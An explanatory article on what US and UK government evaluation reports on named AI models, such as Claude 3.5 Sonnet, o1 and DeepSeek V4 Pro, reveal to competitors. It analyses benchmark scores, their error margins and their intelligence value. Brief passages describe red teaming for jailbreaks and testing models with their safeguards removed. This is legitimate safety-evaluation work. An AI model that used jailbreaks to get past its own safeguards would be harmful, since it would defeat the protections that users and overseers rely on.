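# What government reports on named AI models reveal to rival companies and foreign states

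## What are these government reports, and how are they produced?

The governments of the United States and the United Kingdom each run an institute that tests advanced AI models and publishes some of the results under the model's name. Each report contains a capability profile, which is a set of test results showing what the model can and cannot do in different fields. The reports are mainly meant to give officials, developers and researchers evidence about risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. But because they are public, companies that compete with the model's developer and states that compete with its home country can also use them for competitive intelligence. This is information that a company or state lawfully gathers to judge a rival's position and choose its own actions.

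### The two institutes

A Biden administration executive order established the US institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (US AISI), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

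When the U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the institute CAISI, it gave it two different jobs. CAISI is industry's main contact in government for testing, and it runs unclassified evaluations of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks under voluntary agreements with developers. It also assesses the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and the state of international AI competition. The US government therefore officially uses model tests to judge where foreign rivals stand.

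The unit's name has since changed again. President Trump directed the federal government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported in 2026. The unit's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 mandate almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a call for comments dated 24 November, also uses the new abbreviation. The reports on named models from 2024 to mid-2026 use the older names.

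Britain, too, founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, to deal with dangers such as AI-assisted chemical or biological weapons and a loss of human control over a superintelligent system (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, which kept the abbreviation UK AISI. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced closer work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and a new team on criminal misuse, although Kyle said the institute's work would not change. In a ministerial statement ten days later (UK Parliament, 2025, *AI Security Institute*), he promised that it would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" and share its research with allies.

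The British body has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Neither body has direct regulatory power, and US developers have no legal duty to follow CAISI's advice. An institute without such power needs the developer's consent to see an unreleased model, which presumably gives the developer some influence over what the institute later publishes.

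### How an institute gets access to a model

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Developers publish the weights of open-weight models for download. They keep the weights of closed-weight models private, so customers can use those models only through the developer's service.

The institutes depend on voluntary agreements to test closed models. The US institute, CAISI, reached its first agreements in 2024 with Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 that both continue under updated terms. That month CAISI also reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The agreements cover testing before and after a model's public release, and by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs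 Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some were of models that remained unreleased, so the published reports cover only part of the work.

The same agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. Developers also frequently give evaluators models with reduced or removed safeguards, including the filters and monitors around a model that block harmful requests. When these are active, a model may fail a test only because a filter intervened. Turning them off lets evaluators measure what the model itself can do, although ordinary customers cannot obtain that version.

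Both sides of such an arrangement care about confidentiality. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that in March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing confidential data.

Evaluating an open-weight model requires none of this. CAISI can download the model, run it on government machines and publish the results without asking anyone. NIST lists CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

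### From access to publication

The autumn 2024 test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a useful example because the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) documented it at length. It was also the first time they shared results of parallel testing, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Their technical report describes a limited period of access before Anthropic released the model on 22 October (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

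The institutes first chose four areas to test: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. In biology and cyber, the same skill can help a researcher or an attacker. The institutes included software and AI development because a model that is good at engineering can help build more capable AI. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on method and interpretation.

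Many of the tests were benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so different models can be compared on the same tasks. For biology, US AISI used part of LAB-Bench, a public collection of 1,967 multiple-choice questions on practical research work, such as reading tables in papers or manipulating DNA sequences. US AISI and UK AISI explain that LAB-Bench was chosen because models already matched experts on many textbook-style tests, where a slightly higher score would have shown little, and because it came with scores from PhD-level scientists for comparison. For cyber, US AISI used 40 public challenges, while UK AISI used 47, of which 15 were public and 32 were its own. A test whose questions are not public is called a held-out benchmark, and its advantage is that a developer cannot have trained a model on the answers.

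Other tests treated the model as an agent, meaning a model with access to software tools that it can use over many steps to reach a goal. The procedure is a loop:

1. The evaluators' software sends the model a prompt with the task, a description of the tools and a record of all steps so far.
2. The model replies, usually with some reasoning followed by a proposed action.
3. The software turns the proposal into a command, runs it in an isolated virtual environment and adds the outcome to the record.

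The loop repeats until the agent finishes or reaches its limit. In the US cyber tests of OpenAI's o1 model later that year, the limit was 100 messages per attempt, with ten attempts at each challenge.

The institutes gave the agent several attempts at each task and scored it by Pass@N, the share of tasks it solves at least once in N attempts. If an agent solves 10 of 40 challenges at least once in ten tries, its Pass@10 is 25%, even if it failed nine times out of ten on each of the 10. The measure suits tasks where a user can easily check the result and try again. The institutes also reported a standard error for each average, which is the standard deviation of scores across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If each challenge is counted as solved or not, a model that solves half of 40 challenges has a standard error of about 8 percentage points (0.5/√40). A gap of three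 or four points between two models on such a test is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Before the full run, staff tried preliminary versions of the tests on a smaller "development set", read through the results by hand, and adjusted prompts and software where something had held the model back. This work, called elicitation, aims to draw out a model's best performance with tools, prompts and computing budget, and it can take up much of the effort. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) note in their technical report on o1 that the early version of the model had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so staff rewrote prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. Some faults remained after the full run, so staff went back to the development set and then ran everything a second time.

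The scores in these reports may understate what the models could do. The institutes spent far less on each task than a human worker would have cost, and they expected real users to discover techniques that testers had missed in a few weeks.

Automatic scores also leave out much of how a model succeeds or fails, so scientific experts watched the model at work. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists this method as qualitative probing. For o1, cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were. The safeguards test of Claude used red teaming, in which specialists play the attacker. They looked for jailbreaks, which are inputs that cause a model to answer requests it should refuse.

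A score of, say, 40% means little without a comparison, so the institutes ran many of the same tests on reference models. For the new Claude, these were its predecessor and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, all already publicly available. If a new model does no better in a dangerous field than one that people have used for months, it probably adds little risk. Competitors can also read the scores as a ranking, although both technical reports include a warning that the exercise "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". The warning is justified because, in the Claude test, the institutes had tuned their agents particularly to the two Claude models and gave every model the same number of attempts and messages regardless of what each cost to run.

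Anthropic received the initial findings before it released the model. The public first learned of the test in October, from Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. The government results followed on 19 November, in a web page and a much longer technical report. The web page summarised selected findings in a few paragraphs per field, and the report set out the methods, results on individual tasks, error bars and the agents' tools. UK AISI withheld its biology findings from both.

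### Three kinds of publication

The Claude and o1 reports are examples of reports on a domestic developer's model, made with the developer's cooperation. "Domestic" applies only to the American testers, since British testers also depend on US companies. The developer supplies the model, often before release, and sees the findings early. Some findings appear only in the developer's documentation, not under the institute's own name. For example, Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found.

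The US government now reports more regularly on foreign models, which it tests without the developers' help, than on American ones. CAISI has assessed DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi models, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, all from Chinese companies. The testers use what is available to the public, and they don't have to show the developer the results before publishing them.

Trend reports pool results from many models to describe the field as a whole. UK AISI has favoured this form from early on. Its first technical post presented methods and results for several leading models at once. Its later Frontier AI Trends Report gives figures such as how fast the length of cyber tasks that models can complete unaided is growing. Such a figure describes the frontier and need not identify which company is leading.

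The main reports on single models in NIST's published record include these:

| Date | Model | Institute | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 (published) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic, US) | US AISI and UK AISI | From the developer, before release |
| December 2024 (published) | o1 (OpenAI, US) | US AISI and UK AISI | From the developer, before release |
| April 2026 (tested) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek, China) | CAISI | Open weights |
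| 16 June 2026 (model released) | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | CAISI | Open weights |

The GLM-5.2 entry is a little surprising, because Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments.

### What a profile leaves out

An AI developer's most valuable secrets are the weights of its closed models, the data it trained them on and the methods it used. A competitor who stole the weights could run the model immediately, and one who learned the data and methods could try to build an equally good model. The reports include none of these secrets. They would have little reason to, because in the agent loop the evaluators send prompts, read replies and count successes, none of which requires knowing how Anthropic or OpenAI trained the model. An open-weight model's weights are already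 public, but its training data and methods may still be secret, and testing the finished model does not reveal them.

A capability profile shows how well a model performs in each field, which other models it was compared with, and how much help it had from tools and repeated attempts. The technical reports also describe fairly completely how the institutes measured this performance. A rival laboratory can copy the set-up and run its own model on the 40 public cyber challenges, and once the model in the report is on sale, it can test that one too. It cannot run UK AISI's 32 private challenges or test a version of the model that only the government received.

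## When does a published score tell a competitor something new?

A rival developer that can buy access to a model can learn most of the scores in a government report by rerunning the public tests. The report matters for its marginal information, meaning what it adds to what its reader already knew or could cheaply find out. A report is useful as intelligence only if it is new to the reader, credible, timely, and able to change a decision.

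### The four conditions

Whether a score is new depends on who reads it. SWE-Bench Verified is a public set of 500 software repair tasks. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) allowed up to 500,000 tokens per task, in a weighted count. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and developers charge by the token.) At the listed price of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, a rival could run the whole set for roughly $1,100, even if it paid the higher output rate for every token. Larger models cost several times more, and engineers' time is extra, but any serious developer can afford it. The 73% that CAISI published for GPT-5.4 mini is therefore hardly news to a laboratory, though it may be news to a ministry with no testing staff.

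Credibility matters because developers choose which of their own results to publish. DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. CAISI placed it near GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance and included two whose questions are not public, so its figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's selection. But CAISI has an official mandate to assess foreign competitors, and a reader in China could suspect it of favouring tests on which American models do well. That reader can rerun the public tests but not the private ones, which produced the newest findings.

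Even a true and surprising finding can be published too late to tell a competitor anything new. CAISI estimates that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about eight months. If that is right, a report published eight months after an American model's release would describe a level of ability that a Chinese developer had already reached.

The reader must also have a choice to make. A company that has already put every security engineer it can hire on cyber work gains nothing from learning that a competitor is ahead. The same finding could matter a lot to a company that will decide next month whether to spend its computing budget on cyber or on mathematics.

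### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. A company suspects that a competitor leads it by more than six months in cyber, and gives this claim a probability of 40%. A government report then shows high cyber scores for the competitor's model. The company thinks such a report is 80% likely if the claim is true and 20% likely if it is false, since tests can mislead. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

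(0.40 × 0.80) / (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 73%

Now suppose the company had already tested the public model, and its own results had raised its estimate to 73%. The government used similar tests, so its report would look much the same whether the lead is real or the tests exaggerate it. Say the report is 50% likely if the claim is true and 45% likely if it is false:

(0.73 × 0.50) / (0.73 × 0.50 + 0.27 × 0.45) ≈ 75%

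The same report moves one reader by 33 percentage points and the other by two.

Neither change has any value unless it alters a decision. Suppose that moving a team to cyber costs 6 units of money and brings in 10 units if the competitor is ahead, but nothing if it is not. The move pays only if the probability of a lead is above 60%. At 40%, the company that has run no tests would leave the team where it is, and at 73% it would move it, so high scores in the report would change its decision. Before reading the report, the company expects high scores with a probability of 44%. If the scores are high, moving the team gains about 1.27 units on average (10 × 0.727 − 6). The report is therefore worth about 0.56 units to the company (0.44 × 1.27).

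The company that ran its own tests would move the team whether its estimate was 73% or 75%. A report with low scores would lower the estimate only to about 71%, and the company would still move the team, so the report is of no use to it.

If moving the team costs 8 units, the threshold rises to 80%. Neither company then moves its team, whatever the report contains, so the 33-point change is worth no more than the two-point one. A small change can matter if the reader is close to its threshold, but then the gain is small. With a threshold of 74%, for example, the report would change the better-informed company's decision and be worth about 0.05 units.

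### How much is knowledge of a rival worth?

This way of valuing information comes from decision analysis, the formal study of choices under uncertainty. Ronald Howard set it out in a 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory", which appears again in Howard and Matheson (1984), *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. His example is a company that bids for a contract without knowing its own cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest competing bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. The best it can do is bid 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then asked how much more it could expect to earn if a clairvoyant revealed one or both of the unknowns:

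| What the clairvoyant reveals | Increase in expected profit |
|---|---|
| The company's own cost | 1/96 |
| The lowest competing bid | 27/96 |
| Both | 29/96 |

Knowing the lowest competing bid is worth 27 times as much to a company as knowing its own cost, because the company can then decide whether it wins. Howard joked that this demonstrated the payoff from industrial espionage. Knowing both is worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values.

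The factor of 27 does not apply to AI. A bidder who knows a rival's bid can undercut it at once, but a laboratory that knows its competitor scored 78% still has to work out how to build a model that scores 79%. Capability profiles contain little information about how to do that.

Howard's clairvoyant still sets an upper limit on what any real source could be worth. In the cyber example with the 60% threshold, certain knowledge of whether the competitor leads would be worth 1.6 units to the company that had run no tests, so the report provides about a third of the possible value. Information can be valuable on average and still be useless in many cases. In a 1967 sequel, which Howard and Matheson also include, Howard calculated that knowing the lowest competing bid has a one in four chance of making no difference to the bidder's profit and a one in sixteen chance of reducing it.

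### What an outsider can learn without the government

A company or state that wants to know how good a rival's model is has at least four other sources:

- Paid access. Anyone who can buy a closed model's service can test it on the tasks they care about, including private tests of their own.
- Public benchmarks. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot AI model, relied largely on well-known tests such as Cybench for cyber skills and GPQA for science questions. Another laboratory could have produced much of the same table.
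- The developer's own system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's addendum on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out about four weeks before the two governments' report on it.
- Independent testers. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, maintains a series of abstract reasoning puzzles and keeps some of them from the public. CAISI used one of these semi-private sets itself, so governments have no monopoly on private tests.

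Once a model is on sale, these sources cover most of a typical profile. CAISI describes only two of the nine benchmarks in the DeepSeek V4 evaluation as held-out. A capable rival therefore learns little from a public model's individual scores on public tests, though a ready-made comparison may save it some work.

### What only a government report may add

A published score can tell a competitor something new if the model was tested with its safeguards off, because customers cannot get that version of a closed model. They can try jailbreaks, but a failed jailbreak proves little about what the model can do without safeguards. Government institutes have little advantage in access when they test open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can leave out the developer's filters and retrain the model to refuse less.

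Held-out tests can show differences that public ones miss. CAISI's two software tests of the same four models gave quite different pictures:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held-out) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

The gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is 7 points on the public test and 34 on PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line tools in a different programming language. Developers may have trained on material close to the public test, or PortBench may be harder. A rival with only the public scores would have thought the two models were much closer. But CAISI had not yet published a detailed description of PortBench, so DeepSeek could learn that its model was behind but not which tasks it had failed.

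Human expert baselines, the scores of specialists on the same tasks, help readers interpret a model's result. A score of 60% is impressive if specialists score 50% and mediocre if they score 95%. Rivals can hire specialists too, and some public tests already come with expert scores. Rivals would find it harder to get the opinion of National Security Agency staff, who read o1's transcripts for the US institute. Results on unreleased models most clearly tell competitors something new, because outsiders can't test those models themselves, but the value of these results depends heavily on when they are published.

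A government report can also reveal information that a developer deliberately withheld. Darrough (1993) gives the example of a firm that publishes details of a new product. Shareholders learn about the firm's prospects, but competitors may learn about its strategy. Economists call the resulting loss a proprietary cost. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows.

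Robert Verrecchia's 1983 paper "Discretionary disclosure" explains how the cost of disclosure affects what investors can infer from a firm's silence. If disclosure were free, investors would assume that a silent firm had bad news. The firm with the best news would therefore publish, then the firm with the next best, and so on until only the firm with the worst news stayed silent. If disclosure is costly, firms with middling news also stay silent, so investors can't tell whether a silent firm's news is middling or bad.

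Zhu notes in the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)* that Verrecchia's model assumes disclosure costs the same whatever the news is. This assumption fits AI badly because a developer probably loses more by revealing an outstanding cyber result than a poor one, so it may hide some of its best results. *On Market Concentration and Disclosure* replaces the fixed cost with a model of competing firms, in which the cost rises with the number of competitors and with how easily customers can substitute one product for another. AI developers have many competitors, and their customers can easily substitute one product for another.

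An institute can reduce this ambiguity by choosing its own tests. CAISI used the semi-private ARC reasoning test, which DeepSeek's report did not include, and V4 Pro scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%. CAISI has less freedom to choose the tests for an American developer whose cooperation it needs.

Official confirmation can matter even when the claim is already public, and US secrecy law distinguishes it from rumour. In the 1970s the press speculated at length about the mission of the Glomar Explorer, a ship purportedly sent to raise a sunken Soviet submarine, but the agencies involved refused to confirm or deny that they had records on it. The Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act cites a later court ruling that official acknowledgment "ends all doubt".

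A rival that had dismissed a company's cyber claims as marketing might take them seriously after a government institute reached the same result, though some doubt would remain because a test score has a margin of error and depends on the set-up. The rival learns less if it could easily have checked the claim itself. For example, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result to make sure that it was running the model correctly, but anyone with the weights and enough computing power could have done the same.

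### Can harmless scores become sensitive together?

This section has so far treated each score separately, but the mosaic argument in secrecy law is that insignificant facts can become significant in combination. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) considers this uncontroversial as a statement about the world, but points out that people usually offer it as an argument in legal disputes. Judge Williams of a US appeals court recalled a 1982 article in which the FBI's director, William Webster, discussed how seemingly innocuous information released under the Freedom of Information Act could fit together and described a test called "Operation Mosaic".

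A court decision from the same year is a close parallel to capability profiles. According to the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1982), an appeals court let the US Army withhold its ratings of major combat units from a requester as a sensitive compilation, although the component parts were not necessarily classified. A capability profile is also a set of ratings, one for each field, and a reader could combine it with prices, release dates and job advertisements to guess where a developer is weak.

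A foreign government can usually pay for access to an American model and test it, which it cannot do with an American combat unit. The mosaic argument is therefore weak for public scores of public models, because a rival could collect those scores itself. It is stronger when a report includes information the rival could not otherwise get.

The choice of tests can also be revealing. The Department of Justice's guide describes a case about printouts from Westlaw, a commercial legal database. The court accepted the government's explanation that releasing them could reveal national security information that was not evident from the documents in isolation. Presumably the printouts would have shown what government lawyers were looking up. An institute's list of cyber or biology tests could similarly show which threats worry its officials.

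### The objection that nobody outside can judge novelty

Whether a published score tells a rival something new depends on what the rival already knows, and outsiders rarely know that. Laboratories do not publish all their internal tests of competitors' models, and states do not publish what their spies have found. In the cyber example, the answer depended on whether the company started at 40% or 73%, and an official deciding whether to publish cannot tell which.

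US courts have mostly responded to this kind of uncertainty by trusting the agency that wants secrecy. According to the guide, they ask whether the agency's explanation is logical and plausible, and accept that any prediction of harm is partly speculative. One court refused to assume that related information on the internet reduced the predicted harm. But Davis, a public information specialist at the University of Missouri, argued in an interview with Defense Media Network that the mosaic theory is so ambiguous that governments can use it to withhold whatever they consider dangerous.

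The best reply to the objection is that a report is worth no more to a rival than the money and time needed to reproduce its results. If a rival could get an equally reliable score for $1,100 and a few days' work, the published score saves it at most that much, however little it knew beforehand. An official can estimate this limit from the report itself by checking whether the model is on sale and the test is public.

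Officials can also be asked to specify the harm they expect from publishing a score. Even the executive order on classified information requires the classifying official to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause. For an AI report, that would mean naming a likely reader, a decision the score could change and, if the concern is that the score would reveal more when combined with other information, what that other information is. The order does not govern most published reports, because they are unclassified, but its requirement would still be sensible to adopt.

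Neither reply works as well for a held-out test or an unreleased model. The rival may be unable to buy an equivalent result at any price, in which case replacement cost puts no limit on the score's value. An official can still name a decision that the score might change, but has to guess whether the rival already knows the same thing from another source.

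## What did the 2024 US–UK reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 disclose?

US AISI and UK AISI published their joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, when both models were already public, so a rival could have measured most of the scores itself. The tests were also too small to show which of the leading models was better. Some findings were new, mainly those from private British tests and from specialists who watched the models work.

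The institutes had already cooperated on a smaller scale. In June 2024, UK AISI tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with US AISI, according to a passage from Anthropic's model card quoted in a forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The post's author suspected that Anthropic had given UK AISI only shallow access. By the autumn, at least US AISI had deeper access. It could use a "helpful-only" version of the upgraded model, a version Anthropic did not offer to the public.

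The reports matter today because they set the precedent for joint publication, but their scores are long out of date. The *o1* page in the model database of Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranks o1 first of 86 models at its release and 117th of 240 by June 2026.

### The scores

Anthropic released two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and one in October 2024. The institutes tested the October model and used the June one for comparison. The table gives the main scores from both reports, each with the best score among the reference models.

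| Test | October Claude | Best reference | o1 | Best reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cyber, technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: cyber, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |
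| UK: machine-learning tasks | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |

The cyber scores are Pass@10, so one success in ten attempts counts. The other British scores are average success rates per attempt.

The US cyber challenges came from Cybench, a public collection drawn from four professional-level hacking competitions. In each challenge, the model has to find a hidden string of text called a flag. Cybench also records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. The October Claude, o1 and the reference models solved none of the challenges that had taken the first team more than 75 minutes.

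For the British cyber test, expert reviewers rated 29 of 47 challenges as suited to a technical non-expert, such as a software engineer who knows little about security. They rated another 14 as suited to an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed every task requiring at least apprentice skills in two areas, network operations and the planning and execution of attacks.

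The o1 report gives two different scores for o1 at the apprentice level. In the summary, US AISI and UK AISI put it at 46%, equal to the October Claude's score, but in the detailed results they put it at 36% on 13 challenges. Four successes out of 13 would be 31% and five would be 38%, so the error may be in the lower figure. A competitor could not tell from the report whether o1 had matched Claude or was ten percentage points behind.

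For its machine-learning test, US AISI gave the models nine tasks, such as training a program to identify marine animals in undersea photographs. A score of 0% means the model made no improvement, and 100% means it matched the best human result. The Claude report again gives slightly different figures for the best reference score, 48% in the summary and 46% in the detailed results.

UK AISI's software and reasoning tests consisted of families of similar tasks, just over half of them adapted from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The software tasks included repairing faulty Linux servers, and the reasoning tasks included answering questions by searching the web. The tool-calling faults in the early version of o1 probably lowered its score. In one family of tasks, where the model had to notice that some of its tools were deliberately faulty, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared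 with 73% for o1-preview, OpenAI's earlier and supposedly weaker model. A rival that took o1's 50% in software engineering at face value may have underestimated the product OpenAI later sold.

### Could a rival rank the models?

The scores of 32.5% and 35% on the US cyber test correspond to 13 and 14 successes in 40 challenges. If we treat the challenges as a random sample of similar ones, we can calculate a 95% confidence interval for each score, which is the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with it. Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples, gives intervals of about 20% to 48% for the lower score and 22% to 50% for the higher. These ranges are almost the same, so the test cannot show which model is better.

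The detailed results make the one-challenge lead look even weaker. Two reference models, the June Claude and o1-preview, reached 14 successes because each solved one challenge that the October Claude never solved, and each solved it only once in ten attempts. If those single attempts had failed, all three models would have had 13.

US AISI reran the same 40 challenges for the o1 report. This time the October Claude solved 14 and the June Claude solved 13, so their ranking had reversed within a month.

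US AISI and UK AISI wrote that any gap between the October Claude and the best reference models on this test was smaller than measurement error, and NIST repeated a general warning about margins of error in its web summary. In the o1 report, a score of 35% has a standard error of 7.6 percentage points. The institutes add that their error bars exclude the effect of designing the agent differently, so the real uncertainty is larger.

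The British apprentice-level test was smaller still, with 14 challenges. The October Claude solved five (36%) and the June Claude solved four (29%). The 95% interval for the October result runs from about 16% to 61%.

UK AISI also named four challenges that the October Claude had solved and that both the June Claude and GPT-4o had failed. In the December results, the June Claude solved three of the four. It could presumably have solved those three all along and had been unlucky the first time, so the October Claude's success on them was weak evidence of new skills.

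Two models can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. These models attempted the same challenges, so a reader can compare them one challenge at a time, which removes some of the noise. This comparison favours o1, which solved every challenge that any reference model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did. In total, o1 solved 18 challenges, including all 14 that the October Claude solved.

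If the two models had been equally likely to win each of those four challenges, one of them would have won all four about one time in eight (2 × (1/2)⁴). The result suggests that o1 was better at this kind of challenge but is not conclusive. Of the three cryptography challenges, o1 solved one in every attempt, another in three attempts out of ten, and the third only once.

The machine-learning scores changed even more when US AISI repeated the test. The October Claude fell from 57% to 49%, and the June Claude from 46% to 30%. On a task about making a language model run faster, the June Claude's score fell from 47% to 3%. The detailed results for o1 list eight tasks instead of nine, but the missing task does not explain the fall, since the October Claude had averaged 58% on the other eight the first time. US AISI had also changed the limits on each attempt, including raising the maximum number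 of messages from 60 to 100.

On general reasoning, the October Claude averaged 47% across six families of tasks, and GPT-4o averaged 35%. About two thirds of that gap came from one family, in which the model works out whether various activities are profitable. That family had only four versions of its task. On the other five families, the October Claude led by an average of about five points.

Some differences between the models were statistically clear. On 29 cyber challenges at the technical non-expert level, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90% and GPT-4o solved 52%, and the 95% intervals (about 74% to 96% and 34% to 69%) do not overlap. A competitor could reasonably conclude that GPT-4o was weaker at this work. But GPT-4o had been on sale for months, so the competitor could have tested it directly, and almost any reasonable set of challenges would have shown a gap that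 large.

### What was already public, and what was new?

Before the government report on Claude came out, Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* reported that the October model scored 49% on SWE-Bench Verified, up from 33% for the June version. On Anthropic's internal coding test, the score rose from 64% to 78%. The company also published scores on customer-service tasks, mathematics, science questions and using a computer through its screen. A competitor therefore knew that the new model was better at software work before it saw the governments' results.

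Anthropic disclosed much less about the areas the governments cared about most. In its addendum, it wrote that the model had improved at some kinds of cyber challenge, at software engineering relevant to autonomy, and at knowledge and skills related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it gave no scores for any of these risk evaluations. It mentioned the joint government testing but none of the results. The governments' cyber and biology scores were therefore more specific than anything in the addendum.

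Anthropic left OpenAI's o1 family out of its tables because those models spend a lot of computation before they answer, which it said made comparison difficult. US AISI included o1-preview and found that it performed about as well as the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public cyber challenges. This was new information only to readers who had not tried both models, because o1-preview had been available since September.

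The findings on the October Claude can be sorted by how much they added for a well-equipped competitor:

| Finding | Status when the report came out |
|---|---|
| Better at coding than the June version | Already public, with scores |
| Better at some cyber tasks | Already public, without scores |
| Scores on public cyber, biology and machine-learning tests | Cheaply measurable after release |
| Better at sequence questions in biology with software tools | Cheaply measurable after release |
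| Public jailbreaks get past its safeguards | Cheaply measurable after release |
| Scores on UK AISI's private cyber challenges | New |
| Resistance to UK AISI's privately developed attack | New |
| Specialists' observations of how it failed | New, though customers could make similar ones |
| The institutes' adapted tests and grading methods | New |

The most striking result in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* was o1's lead on the public cyber challenges, which any customer could check by rerunning the tests. The report gives the model's release date as 5 December 2024, while Epoch AI gives 17 December. UK AISI lists the report under 18 December, so a rival had either about two weeks or one day to test the model before the report came out.

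The results on UK AISI's private challenges were the clearest case of information that a competitor could not buy. UK AISI found that the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed slightly worse on these than on public challenges. This could mean that the model had seen some of the public challenges, or their solutions, in training. But the two sets were small and differed in difficulty, and UK AISI considered the comparison highly uncertain. A competitor would have learned little from it about Anthropic's training data.

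The specialists' observations revealed more about the model's weaknesses. UK AISI staff gave the October Claude hints on challenges it had failed, or stepped in when it got stuck, to find out how much help it needed. In one hard challenge, it consistently found two of the three vulnerabilities but could not exploit the central cryptographic weakness, even with extra hints. In a network challenge, it could make a correct plan but could not carry it out.

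In a programming task, staff noticed that the October Claude tried a wider variety of solutions than the comparison models, but did not test its programs on a small part of the data first or measure which parts of them ran slowly. Anthropic could use this observation to improve its next model. A competitor could also use it, perhaps to advertise its own model's strengths, but would first want to check whether its own model made the same mistakes. It could not have learned what to check for from a score of 66%.

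### Biology with and without software tools

US AISI tested the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,166 questions from five parts of LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. Without tools, the model performed significantly worse than PhD-level experts on four parts and about as well as the experts on the fifth, which tests reading tables.

US AISI then gave the model a programming environment with ordinary bioinformatics software. The model's results on questions about DNA and protein sequences improved significantly, and it did slightly better than the human experts and better than the reference models. This was a fairer comparison with the experts, who had also been free to use software. The tools had no clear effect on questions about cloning, meaning the assembly of DNA molecules in a laboratory.

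The sequence result is statistically much more reliable than the cyber scores. The sequence part had 600 questions, so the standard error of a score cannot exceed about two percentage points. The cloning part had only 33, so its standard error could be almost nine points.

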